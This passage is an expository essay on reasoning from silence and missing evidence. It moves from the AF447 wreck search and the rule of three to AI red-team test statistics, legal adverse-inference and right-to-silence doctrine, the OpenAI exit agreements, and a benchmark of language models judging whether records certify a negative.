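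If both beacons survived or failed together, the blind-spot formula applies with *b* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.9. One pass by a ship gives a ratio of 0.28, and further passes cannot bring it below 0.2. The team also allowed for independent failures, which raised their estimate of the ships' chance of detection from 72% to 77%. They still doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed neither had worked.

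In April 2011, after a week of sonar searching, investigators found the wreck in an area that the ships had thoroughly covered. One of the beacons gave no signal even with a full battery. In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), the statistician A. H. Welsh points out that searchers who had treated the area as cleared would not have found the aircraft. In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), the team concedes that one map allowing for both working and dead beacons would have been better than two. Hearing no signal would then have raised their belief that the beacons were dead as well as lowered their belief that the wreck was nearby.

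Stone and colleagues were more suspicious of an earlier null result. For almost six days after the crash, aircraft and ships had seen no debris on the surface. The team thought a working search was unlikely to miss everything for so long, so they assumed a 70% chance that this one had been ineffective for unknown reasons. The failed search could then reduce the probability of any location to no less than 0.7 times its previous value.

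That 70% was a subjective estimate, and repeating a search cannot improve such an estimate much. A better check is to give the test something it ought to find. The auditor could scan a receipt she has altered herself. The sonar teams had a similar check by luck, because their equipment picked up objects as small as oil drums on the seabed. For AI tests, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a *positive control*, a model known to have the capability in question. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much a blind spot such as weak elicitation has affected a clean result.

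### Rates and the rule of three

A forged invoice is either in the files or not, but an AI model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so an evaluator usually wants to know how often it succeeds. Even if every observed attempt failed, the true success rate could be above zero.

Suppose the model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

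n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives the *rule of three*:

**95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3/n**

If an evaluator tries 100 times to elicit a behavior and never sees it, she can exclude rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. To exclude rates above 1 in 1,000, she needs about 3,000 attempts without seeing it. The 95% means that if the true rate were in the excluded range, she would see no instances less than 5% of the time. Her confidence that the rate is below that range also depends on how likely she thought that was before testing.

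*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces statisticians' use of bounds like this back to 1934. They are easy to build into software. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how many records in a database match a description by checking a random sample. When the sample contains no match, the tool shows "fewer than" some number instead of zero. It uses a 90% bound, which is about 2.3/*n*.

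A rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts at that rate has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000), and a popular model gets far more than 1,000 requests. Very small samples can miss much higher rates. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) put each prompt to a model 100 times and found failures about 5.5% of the time, even at the setting that makes answers least random. A prompt with that failure rate would produce no failures in three attempts about 84% of the time.

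The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that when testers try to break a model's safeguards and find no risks, the risks are not necessarily low. Kaur thinks distrust of such tests has gone too far and calculates what they can show. Excluding a harm rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 trials with no harm, and seven of the eight public test suites in the analysis are large enough. Excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, but the largest suite has only 2,100.

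The same clean result can be strong evidence about common harms and weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose an evaluator runs 520 prompts on a model and initially thinks its harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. If no prompt produces a harmful response, her belief in the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers her belief in the higher rate only to about 44%.

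These figures assume independent trials. But test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one wording will tend to refuse the others. Kaur corrects for this with a formula from survey sampling, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%. Kaur counts an expert's 100 attempts as a single independent trial if each attempt builds on the last.

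The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. When Kaur compared two well-known test suites with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The test prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check this.

### Testing for the absence of a capability

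*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a formal test for claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The evaluator chooses a threshold, such as a success rate of 1 in 1,000, and assumes that the model succeeds at least that often. She rejects this assumption only if the model succeeds so rarely in testing that the result would be improbable if the assumption were true. The test is *one-sided* because only a low success rate counts against the assumption.

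The starting assumption affects what a small test can show. The clinical trials that Altman and Bland criticised began by assuming no difference between treatments, so a trial that was too small could seem to confirm that assumption. Here, a small test is not enough to clear the model. If the model never succeeds, the rule of three applies, and the evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts to clear it. If it succeeds once, she needs about 4,700.

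An evaluator who stopped a test whenever the results looked good would break the 5% limit on errors, because she would have many chances to stop on a lucky run. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi instead use a *sequential test*, which updates a likelihood ratio after each attempt and stops when the ratio crosses a limit set in advance. When the capability is absent, this gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average. It still needs at least about 3,000 clean attempts, because any procedure that stopped sooner would too often pass a model exactly at the threshold. It therefore saves trials only in larger tests that allow a few successes.

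Testing for many capabilities makes mistakes more likely. If a model has ten dangerous capabilities, all exactly at the threshold, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring one absent, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 40%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten capabilities the evaluator would need about 5,300 clean attempts for each one instead of 3,000. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a less strict correction, named after the statistician Simes. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses the same problem for engineers who monitor many possible failures, most of which have never occurred.

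Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published AI evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were *underpowered* at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The evaluators had run too few trials to have a good chance of supporting those claims, even if the claims were true. This makes the evidence weak, but it does not show that the models had the capabilities. More trials would not be enough if every attempt missed the same thing.

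### Files that nobody read

A different approach is to work out what the evidence guarantees without assuming anything about the part that nobody examined. The auditor has read 80 of the 100 files and found them all clean, and the other 20 are in the locked cabinet. If her reading was reliable, the number of bad files is between 0 and 20, and these limits are called *worst-case bounds*. Manski gives the general rule that the bounds on a share are always as far apart as the share of missing data, which here is 20 percentage points.

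A larger sample doesn't narrow the bounds. If the company sent her 1,000 files and a fifth were locked away, the bounds would still be 20 percentage points apart. Manski therefore separates this problem from ordinary statistical error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

Many researchers avoid such wide bounds by assuming that their data are *missing at random*. In the simplest version of this assumption, whether a file is missing has nothing to do with what is in it. If someone had picked the 20 locked files by lottery, the chance of two bad files both ending up in the cabinet would have been less than 4% (20/100 × 19/99). The auditor could then say with 95% confidence that there was at most one bad file, instead of at most 20.

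The assumption fails whenever the contents of a file affect its chance of being missing. A manager might lock up the claims he should never have approved. It can also fail without bad intent. Complicated claims might be more likely to contain fraud and, because they take longer to process, more likely to be in the cabinet. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), which analyses an HIV survey in Malawi, points out that researchers cannot test the assumption without the missing data. People who suspect they have HIV may be more likely to avoid a test. Manski considers the assumption highly credible only in an ideal randomised experiment where everyone takes the assigned treatment and nobody drops out.

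Worst-case bounds show how much of the auditor's conclusion rests on an assumption, because any narrower range requires one. The usual complaint is that the bounds are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran, who had helped propose a similar approach in 1954, held that view by 1977. The complaint is fair if the auditor has to decide something today, and "between 0 and 20" also leaves out her reasonable belief that most files are honest.

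The auditor can also choose an assumption between the two extremes. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes *bounded-variation* assumptions, which limit how far the missing cases may differ from the observed ones. If she assumes that the fraud rate in the cabinet is at most 10 percentage points higher than in the files she read, the cabinet holds at most two bad files. She would need a reason for choosing 10 points instead of 50, and the best place to find one is in how the files came to be locked away.

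## Why a witness or record is missing

People, like files, can be unavailable to an auditor for many reasons, and what she can infer from their silence depends on the reason. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a department head approved travel claims he knew were false. Five people could tell her more, but she hears from none of them.

- His deputy died of a heart attack before anyone planned the audit.
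- A temporary clerk processed the claims, but the agency that supplied her has closed and nobody has her address.
- A bookkeeper signed an agreement, when he left, not to discuss the company.
- A former colleague dislikes the department head, has the auditor's phone number and loves to talk.
- The department head himself keeps a log of his reasons for each approval, and refuses to show it to her.

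The table gives the likelihood ratio of each person's silence, using invented figures:

| Source | Silent if true | Silent if false | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead deputy | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| Unreachable clerk | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| Bound bookkeeper | 95% | 99% | 0.96 | 49% |
| Eager colleague | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 10% |
| Department head with the log | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |

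The colleague's silence counts considerably in the department head's favor and his own counts considerably against him, while the other missing evidence makes little difference. These ratios would change if the evidence were missing for different reasons. If people like the clerk disappear 30% of the time when there is a fraud to hide and 10% of the time otherwise, her disappearance has a ratio of 3. If the log also contained medical details about staff, an honest manager might refuse to show it almost as often as a dishonest one, so his refusal would be very weak evidence against him. An AI developer that denies an evaluator access to a model may likewise have an innocent commercial reason.

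The bookkeeper's agreement is separate evidence from his silence. If the company gives the same agreement to everyone who leaves, the auditor learns nothing from his signature. If the company asks for a signature three times as often when it has something to hide, the agreement has a likelihood ratio of 3, but his silence afterwards still has a ratio close to 1.

### Motives and constraints

The auditor guessed the percentages in her table. Young and colleagues offer a way to calculate them from what the auditor knows about a source, using a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables in which the probabilities of each depend on a few of the others. In their network, what a source says depends on the source's belief, the direction and strength of the source's bias, and the pressure on the source to be accurate. The source's belief depends on the truth and on the source's expertise. An expert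 believes whatever is true, and someone without expertise has no belief.

The model then has simple rules for what she does:

- If her bias is weak, she says what she believes, or nothing if she has no belief.
- If her bias is strong and her belief agrees with it, she says what she believes.
- If her bias is strong and her belief doesn't support it, she makes the biased claim anyway when the pressure to be accurate is low, and stays silent when it is high.

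Suppose the auditor asks the department head's loyal assistant whether her boss acted honestly, at a hearing where she would lose her job for lying. She wants to say yes. If there is an 80% chance that she knows the truth, she will be silent 100% of the time if he was dishonest and only 20% of the time if he was honest. Her silence is then 5 times as likely if he was dishonest, which raises the auditor's probability that he was dishonest from 50% to 83%. If there is only a 20% chance that she knows, the ratio falls to 1.25 and the probability rises only to 56%. The silence of an enemy who wanted to say he was dishonest would shift the probability by the same amounts in the other direction.

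Young and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. In their first study, 325 British participants read eight dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about an expert report on tax reforms. The politician was either the finance minister or a very junior member of parliament, and the question came either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. The question was either whether the reforms had made the nation richer or whether they had worsened its debt. A separate group of 49 people estimated the politicians' biases, expertise and need to be accurate. The model's predictions from these estimates explained 98% of the variation in participants' average answers, although there were only eight averages to fit.

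The other study went less well. Participants read that Keith said nothing when asked whether his colleague Carl had done something wrong, such as embezzling money. When Keith was Carl's friend, participants drew the conclusions the model predicts. When he was Carl's enemy, the model predicted that they would find his silence most reassuring if he worked with Carl every day and was asked at an official enquiry. Instead, they were more reassured when he rarely saw Carl and was asked at a company party. Young and colleagues suspect that participants expected Keith to be loyal to a co-worker even if he disliked him, but they have not found a way to add loyalty to the model that reproduces the results. A programming error also lost nearly half the data.

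Workplace investigations look more like the study that went badly, so an investigator who uses the model should ask what else might keep a source quiet, such as loyalty or fear of reprisals. Young and colleagues note that the model would need another variable for sources with an overriding reason not to speak, such as pending legal proceedings. If everyone obeyed a total ban on speaking, the ratio would return to 1.

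### When silence is bad news

The department head's refusal looked suspicious because the log could have cleared him. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately formalized this reasoning, arguing that a party who can prove good news will do so and that silence is therefore a sign of bad news.

Suppose each employee has a bank statement that proves what share of his expense claim was genuine, and these shares are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Employees can hide their statements but can't forge them. When an employee shows his statement, the auditor reimburses the share it proves. She pays everyone else the average share she expects among employees who don't show one.

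1. If nobody showed a statement, she would pay everyone 50%. Anyone whose claim was more than 50% genuine would do better by showing his.
2. Once those people do, the silent ones average 25%, so she pays them 25%. Now everyone above 25% wants to show his statement.
3. The average falls to 12.5%, then to 6.25%, and so on. In the end everyone with any genuine expenses shows his statement, and she treats silence as proof that the whole claim was false.

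Economists call this *unravelling*. The argument is powerful because nobody has to force the employees to disclose anything, but it depends on several assumptions that often fail.

*Proof may be costly.* Suppose getting a bank statement costs an employee 10% of the value of his claim. An employee whose claim is 20% genuine would be left with 10% after paying for the statement. If everyone below 20% stays silent, the silent employees' claims are 10% genuine on average, so he gains nothing by paying for proof. His silence then shows only that his claim is somewhere below 20% genuine.

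*The party may not have the evidence.* Suppose a share *q* of employees have lost their statements by accident, and the auditor can't tell who they are. Employees with bad statements can then hide among them. Those who still have statements show them only if they prove more than some cutoff *t*, and *t* must equal the average among everyone who is silent. This gives:

**(1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0**

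If half the employees have lost their statements, *t* is about 41%. Silence then counts only mildly against an employee, since the average for all employees is 50%. Even if only one in ten has lost theirs, *t* is 24%, well above zero. A small doubt about whether the evidence exists can therefore protect many people who are hiding it.

*The audience may not notice.* If the auditor forgets that statements exist and pays every silent employee 50%, everyone who deserves less will keep quiet, and she will pay them on average twice what they deserve. Laboratory tests of such games often find that people trust silence too much.

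Lawyers use a similar argument. In *On the Absence of Evidence*, the legal philosopher Tuzet quotes the American judge Richard Posner, reasoning that a party who could cheaply obtain favourable evidence but doesn't present it is probably hiding something unfavourable. In an example Tuzet takes from the legal scholar David Kaye, a woman concedes that either of two men could be her child's father, has one tested, and inexplicably ignores the other. Even if the test points to the man she is suing, her case is weaker than if she had ruled out the other man.

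Posner's condition that the evidence be cheap to obtain matters, and so does the condition that it would settle something. Tuzet describes a man charged with intending to sell marijuana from a field on his land. The man wanted to show that his bank records contained no large sums, and argued that the government would have used the records if they had. The judge refused to admit them because too many other things could explain the absence of large sums. For example, a drug dealer might avoid banks.

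### Absent witnesses in court

An *adverse inference* is a conclusion drawn against a party because it failed to produce evidence it could have produced. The UK Supreme Court's *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021) concerned a postman, born in Nigeria and qualified in computing, who applied for more than 30 management and IT jobs at Royal Mail. He got none of them and claimed racial discrimination. Royal Mail called two managers as witnesses who knew how recruitment generally worked, but nobody who had rejected him. He argued that the employment tribunal should have drawn an adverse inference from this.

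Lord Leggatt, writing for a unanimous court, thought that judges had made such questions too technical, and that they were a matter of "ordinary rationality". He listed some considerations that will naturally be relevant:

- whether the witness was available
- what relevant evidence the witness could reasonably be expected to give
- what other evidence there was on the same point
- how much the point mattered to the whole case

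The first two are close to the questions of how likely the witness would have been to speak and what she would have said. The others limit how much the answers can change the verdict.

Mr Efobi argued that the tribunal should have inferred that the successful candidates were of a different race from him, and that the recruiters had known his race. The court saw no reason to infer either. Nobody expects a company to call witnesses on the chance that they remember something that helps its opponent. Royal Mail received thousands of job applications, and some of the recruiters worked for an outside agency. An employer that had not discriminated might easily not have called the recruiters either, so the likelihood ratio for their absence was not far from 1.

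Even if the tribunal had drawn both inferences, Mr Efobi would still have lost, because a difference in race and a difference in treatment show only that discrimination is possible. The court's decision was also legally narrow, because on appeal he had to show that no reasonable tribunal could have declined to draw the inferences. If he had first produced enough evidence to require an explanation from Royal Mail, the recruiters' absence might have weakened the company's case.

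American law requires an explanation sooner. Under the *McDonnell Douglas* rule, which Tuzet discusses, a qualified applicant who lost a job to someone of another race wins if the employer offers no evidence in response. Posner defends this by arguing that an employer with an innocent reason could easily have given it. This is the disclosure argument again, and it is persuasive if employers keep records of why they reject people, since a recruiter sifting thousands of forms may not remember.

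English courts also expect the party who wants the inference to justify it. *Court drawing an adverse inference from the failure of a party*, from the barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row, reports that under a later case, *Ahuja*, that party must show that the opponent might have called the witness and that the witness had material evidence. The party must also state the precise inference and explain how other evidence supports it. An investigator outside court could usefully do the same, because "they must be hiding something" is too vague to assign a probability to.

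### Lost and destroyed records

When a company deletes emails that a court needs, the judge has to decide whether to hold the loss against the company. Rule 37(e) has governed this decision in US federal courts since December 2015. It applies when a party should have kept electronic information for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. But the judge may presume that the information was unfavourable, or tell a jury that it may do so, only after finding that the party *intended* to deprive the other side of it.

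EDRM's *Rule 37*, a page from an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, reproduces the drafting committee's note on why the reason for a loss matters. Someone who destroys evidence to keep it out of court probably thinks it is damaging, but someone who loses it through carelessness, even gross carelessness, may have lost evidence that would have helped them. Assuming that carelessly lost evidence was damaging could therefore change the outcome of a trial in a way the evidence itself would not have.

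The committee was settling a disagreement. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, five federal appeals courts had held that negligence could be enough, at least in some circumstances. Their view has some merit, because the party that lost the evidence had a duty to keep it, intent is hard to prove, and a strict requirement of intent rewards a party that can make deliberate deletion look like an accident.

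The committee's reasoning holds for losses known to be careless, but often nobody knows why a record disappeared. Suppose that companies carelessly lose their emails 10% of the time, whether or not they did anything wrong. In addition, guilty companies deliberately delete them 10% of the time, and innocent ones 1% of the time. An unexplained loss is then 20/11, or about 1.8, times as likely if the company is guilty, which raises a 50% suspicion to 65%. Proof of intent would raise the ratio to 10, and proof of carelessness would lower it to 1. An investigator can use the 1.8 figure. But a federal judge who cannot find intent may not tell the jury to infer that the lost emails were unfavourable, though the judge may still let the jury consider the loss with the other evidence.

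Rule 37(e) does not cover paper, so a court may treat a shredded letter differently from a deleted email. The rule also leaves judges free to draw the traditional inference against a party that, like the department head with his log, still has the evidence and won't present it.

### The right to silence

Courts are most cautious about drawing conclusions from silence when the silent person is on trial. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Griffin v. California* (1965), a man was tried for murdering a woman he had been with on the evening she died. He did not testify about his guilt. The prosecutor told the jury that the dead woman could not give her side of the story and that the defendant would not. The judge told the jurors that if the defendant failed to deny or explain facts he must have known about, they could treat that as a sign the evidence against him was true. The jury convicted him.

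The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to testify against themselves, forbids prosecutors to comment on a defendant's silence and judges to tell juries that it is evidence of guilt. The Court reasoned partly that silence does not reliably indicate guilt, because innocent people may avoid the witness stand if they are nervous and would make a bad impression, or if the prosecution could then reveal their earlier convictions. It also reasoned that penalizing defendants for using a right weakens that right.

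Justice Potter Stewart dissented, joined by Justice Byron White. He thought comment by a prosecutor was very far from the compulsion the amendment was written to prevent, when courts imprisoned or mutilated people who refused to answer. A later article in the *Michigan Law Review*, *The Fifth Amendment and the Inference of Guilt from Silence*, criticises the Court for never examining how heavy a burden such comment places on a defendant. *The Extraordinary Trajectory of Griffin* (2017) points out that the decision also left open how to treat silence before trial and in civil cases.

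In England, by contrast, the *Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994* lets a court or jury draw "such inferences from the failure as appear proper" when a defendant relies at trial on a fact that he did not mention to the police but could reasonably have been expected to. It allows similar inferences when he declines to testify. Police Professional's *Silence of the accused* traces the change to a similar law introduced in Northern Ireland in 1988. Before the change, an English judge made a legal error by inviting the jury to wonder why a man had not mentioned self-defence to the police.

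According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Adverse Inferences*, the rules on silence were aimed mainly at the "ambush defence", in which a defendant says nothing to the police and then surprises the prosecution with a story at trial. Refusing to answer questions triggers the rule on police interviews only if the defendant later relies on something he left out.

Suppose 80% of people with a genuine alibi mention it when the police question them, and people who invent an alibi do so only after questioning. Other things being equal, an alibi that first appears at trial is then five times as likely to be invented as genuine. But if solicitors tell nearly everyone to say nothing, and only 10% of people with a genuine alibi mention it, the ratio falls to about 1.1.

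English law has several safeguards for suspects who may have good reasons to stay silent. A court cannot convict on silence alone, and it cannot draw any inference from silence at a police station if the suspect had no chance to consult a solicitor. The CPS lists illness, confusion, intoxication and shock among the reasons that may justify silence. If the police reveal almost nothing about their case, a solicitor may have good reason to advise silence. If the defendant says he was following legal advice, the jury must consider whether he genuinely relied on it and whether that was reasonable. In one case the police had questioned a man about the wrong date, and the Court of Appeal held that the jury should not have been allowed to count his silence against him.

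The English rule follows the probabilities more closely if jurors can tell a frightened innocent person from a guilty one. The American rule protects people whom jurors would misjudge, but it ignores some real evidence. Neither rule implies that a defendant's silence always has a ratio of 1. Tuzet makes a related point about the presumption of innocence, which he regards as a decision to *treat* someone as innocent rather than a conclusion that he is. When witnesses invoke the Fifth Amendment, as some did in Robert Mueller's inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 US election, an investigator outside court still has to estimate how often innocent people would do the same.

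### The OpenAI exit agreements

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI's exit agreements restricted what departing employees could say about the company. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, chief executive Sam Altman later said the company had removed the clauses that month. The clauses had required employees to remain silent and let the company revoke stock options it had already granted them.

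Before outsiders knew about the terms, the lack of public criticism from OpenAI's former staff looked reassuring, because they seemed free to speak and some of them presumably cared about safety. An outsider might have been 50% confident that OpenAI had a serious safety problem and thought there was a 10% chance that a contract silenced its former employees. If each former employee would behave like the eager colleague in the auditor's table when free to speak, and like the bookkeeper when bound, the silence of one would lower the outsider's belief in a serious problem to about 17%.

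If the same clause bound everyone, it could have kept them all quiet, so the silence of ten former employees would lower the outsider's estimate of the probability of a safety problem only to about 13%. Treating their silences as ten independent pieces of evidence against a problem would have made one seem almost impossible.

Once the outsider learns that the clause did bind former staff, one former employee's silence should leave the outsider's belief at 49%, almost exactly where it began. The silence is no longer reassuring, but it doesn't mean that former staff had something terrible to report, because the clause would keep them quiet whether or not there was a problem.

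The clauses themselves are mostly evidence that a company wants to avoid criticism. It might threaten to take back stock options because its models are unsafe, because it fears bad publicity of any kind, or because a lawyer wrote a harsh template that nobody questioned. The clauses are evidence of unsafe models only to the extent that unsafe companies use them more often than safe ones, and nobody has measured that difference.

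They also don't discredit the criticism that did appear. Jan Leike, a former OpenAI safety researcher, claimed that the company had not kept its promise to dedicate at least 20% of its computing resources to safety. Altman reaffirmed the promise. Checking whether it was kept requires the company's computing records. OpenAI controls those records and could show them to an outsider, so the disclosure argument applies to them much better than to the silence of its former staff.

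Altman said that the company removed the clauses so that employees could "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so". Silence since then could be stronger evidence that someone has no concerns, but only if they know they are free to speak and believe the company won't punish them in some other way. Some may still keep quiet out of loyalty to friends who work there, or because they hope to work in the industry again. An investigator could ask each person what they signed and whether it still applies, but a strict enough agreement would forbid them to answer.

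## How people and language models misread missing evidence

An investigator can know how to weigh silence and still forget to do it. Four mistakes turn a gap in the evidence into a false conclusion:

- *Reading "not examined" as "examined and clean".* The auditor reads 80 files and finds no fraud, and her manager tells the board that all 100 are clean.
- *Ignoring how the visible evidence was selected.* A department head sends her his ten tidiest claims, and she takes them as typical of his department.
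- *Counting repeated blind tests as independent.* She runs 60 receipts through a scanner that blurs everything, and treats the lack of any flags as 60 separate signs of honesty.
- *Treating a closed file as a complete one.* The personnel office closed a complaint in March, and a new manager assumes that anything missing from the folder never happened.

The word "closed" makes it easier to misread what is missing from a file. An office closes a file when it stops working on it, even if the file is incomplete. Readers can assume that a train doesn't run if it isn't in the railway timetable, because the timetable is meant to list every train, but they can't assume that something didn't happen because a closed file doesn't mention it.

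### When people accept an argument from ignorance

Oaksford and Hahn predicted that people would find arguments from ignorance, such as "no one has found any side effects", more convincing after more testing. They checked this with written dialogues in which one character tries to persuade another. Participants found an argument stronger when it rested on 50 studies instead of one, and when the listener already leaned towards the conclusion. Positive evidence also convinced them more than negative evidence.

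That experiment used only two topics, so Hahn and colleagues ran another with four new ones and 73 students and staff at Cardiff University. Participants rated how convinced a character should be, from 0 to 10. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. The source's reliability mattered much more. Arguments from a reliable source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, while those from an unreliable one, such as passers-by in a television interview, averaged 3.21. The small gap between positive and negative arguments is weak evidence about how people interpret silence, because in one dialogue the negative version argued that privatising public transport is not beneficial, which differs from looking for benefits and finding none.

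In their second experiment, which came closer to real silence, 72 undergraduates judged conclusions drawn from a newspaper archive, a library catalogue, a train timetable and a set of hospital notes. For example, they judged whether a secret treaty between two countries exists if the archive never mentions it. Some participants saw the argument in the form of the ghost example, in which somebody concludes that the treaty exists because the archive never *denies* it.

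Participants always found silence less convincing than a direct statement, but how much less depended on the source. Even arguments in the ghost form averaged 3.36, well above zero. Participants preferred that form for the library catalogue, giving 6.16 to the conclusion that a book is on the shelf because the catalogue doesn't say it isn't, and 4.0 to the conclusion that it is missing because the catalogue doesn't say it is there. So people treat some sources as more complete than others. It is harder to tell whether they adjust by the right amount, because the experiment did not measure how complete each participant thought the catalogue or the archive was.

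### Forgetting what was not shown

The Cardiff participants could not overlook the missing evidence, because it was mentioned in the argument they were given. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested people who had to remember the missing evidence for themselves.

A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the side of 100 they had guessed, and added numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

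In one round, most participants (74) saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, and the possible values below 100 average 70, so the best estimate of the average of all six numbers was (520 + 140) / 6, or 110. Someone who forgot the hidden numbers and averaged the visible ones would say 130. The median answer was 120. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers, plus a 70 in place of each hidden one, and their median answer was 110.

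Few people consistently corrected halfway, although the median of 120 makes it look as if they did. Of the 224 participants across three versions of the experiment, 74 were close to the correct method and 51 ignored the hidden numbers completely or almost completely. Most of the others changed their approach from round to round.

The arithmetic was not the main obstacle. When Enke asked participants directly for the average of draws above 100, or of draws below 100, almost 80% got it right. He suspected that the hidden numbers simply did not come to mind, and ran further versions to check:

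- He hid numbers at random, so that there was no selection to correct for. Many participants still averaged only what they could see.
- He made the visible numbers harder to average, for example 150, 104, 148 and 114 instead of four 130s. The hidden numbers were 70s in both cases, but participants with the harder sums forgot them more often.
- He added a hint telling participants to pay attention to the numbers they were not shown. On a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the average of the visible numbers, the mean error fell from 0.5 to 0.3.

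An auditor working through complicated accounts is in a similar position to Enke's participants who had the harder sums. The hint suggests that a box on her form for evidence she has not seen might remind her that some is missing, but she would still not know how far to adjust, because an auditor seldom knows how a manager chose which claims to send. Enke's participants knew exactly how the computer chose what to show.

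Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found the same neglect in an investment game where players learned from other people's results. The bias grew when the other players were more sophisticated, plausibly because skilled investors avoid more of the bad projects, so their results look better than those of the average project. The auditor could make a similar mistake if a careful manager had already removed the worst claims from the pile.

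Nobody in those games was trying to mislead the player. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied a game in which one player has private information and decides whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and held back bad news, and many of the others were not suspicious enough of the silence. Under the unravelling argument, they would have treated silence as the worst possible news. The informed players' expectations of the others' reactions were accurate on average, and those who held back more did so in line with these expectations.

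Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when players did not get repeated feedback. Enke told 75 participants the true average after each of six practice rounds and saw no improvement. Six rounds may have been too few, or learning the true average may not have made people think of the hidden numbers. Investigators usually get less feedback than either group, since an auditor may never find out what was in a cabinet she could not open.

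### "Certified negative" or "unknown"

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make similar mistakes when asked whether a record mentions a person or an event. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) built a test for these mistakes in *When Absence Is Evidence*.

In one question, a model must decide whether a fictional conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. The model is given three titles, none of which contains the phrase. The question has two versions, which differ only in where the titles come from. If they come from the conference's "master index", the right answer is "certified negative", meaning the record supports a definite no. If they come from its "highlights digest", the right answer is "unknown".

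The main dataset has 2,500 such pairs, covering student records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal rules and lists of publications. In half the pairs, the weaker record is partial or doesn't show that it is complete. In the other half, it is complete but covers the wrong thing, such as an index of the conference's main track when the question covers all tracks. A model that always answered "no" or always answered "unknown" would get half the questions right, so Min and colleagues also counted how often a model got both questions in a pair right.

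The experiment covered three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. The naive prompt asked the model to answer "unknown" or "certified negative" without explaining when each applied. The definition-aware prompt added the rule that "certified negative" requires a record that is complete for the exact question. Other prompts built on that rule, or asked the model to write down what the question and the record each cover before judging whether the record is complete. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of "unknown" questions that the model wrongly labelled "certified negative". The second is the percentage of "certified negative" questions that it wrongly labelled "unknown".

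| Prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 41 / 12 | 37 / 22 | 76 / 1 |
| Definition-aware | 13 / 20 | 27 / 13 | 45 / 5 |
| Definition-aware, step by step | 12 / 8 | 28 / 4 | 25 / 5 |
| Definition-aware, "unknown" if in doubt | 12 / 22 | 13 / 31 | 31 / 7 |
| Definition-aware, with a second check | 17 / 13 | 9 / 42 | 52 / 2 |
| Write down both scopes | 13 / 11 | 20 / 14 | 56 / 2 |
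| Write down both scopes, step by step | 18 / 7 | 25 / 4 | 40 / 2 |

With the naive prompt, all three models were more likely to give an unjustified "no" than an unnecessary "unknown". Stating the rule helped, and also asking for step-by-step reasoning helped more. Haiku got both halves right in 48% of pairs with the naive prompt, 67% with the rule and 80% with both.

Telling a model to be cautious mostly replaced one error with the other. With the second check, Qwen made far fewer unjustified denials, but it answered "unknown" to 42% of the questions it could have settled from the record. An investigator using it that way would miss many real null results.

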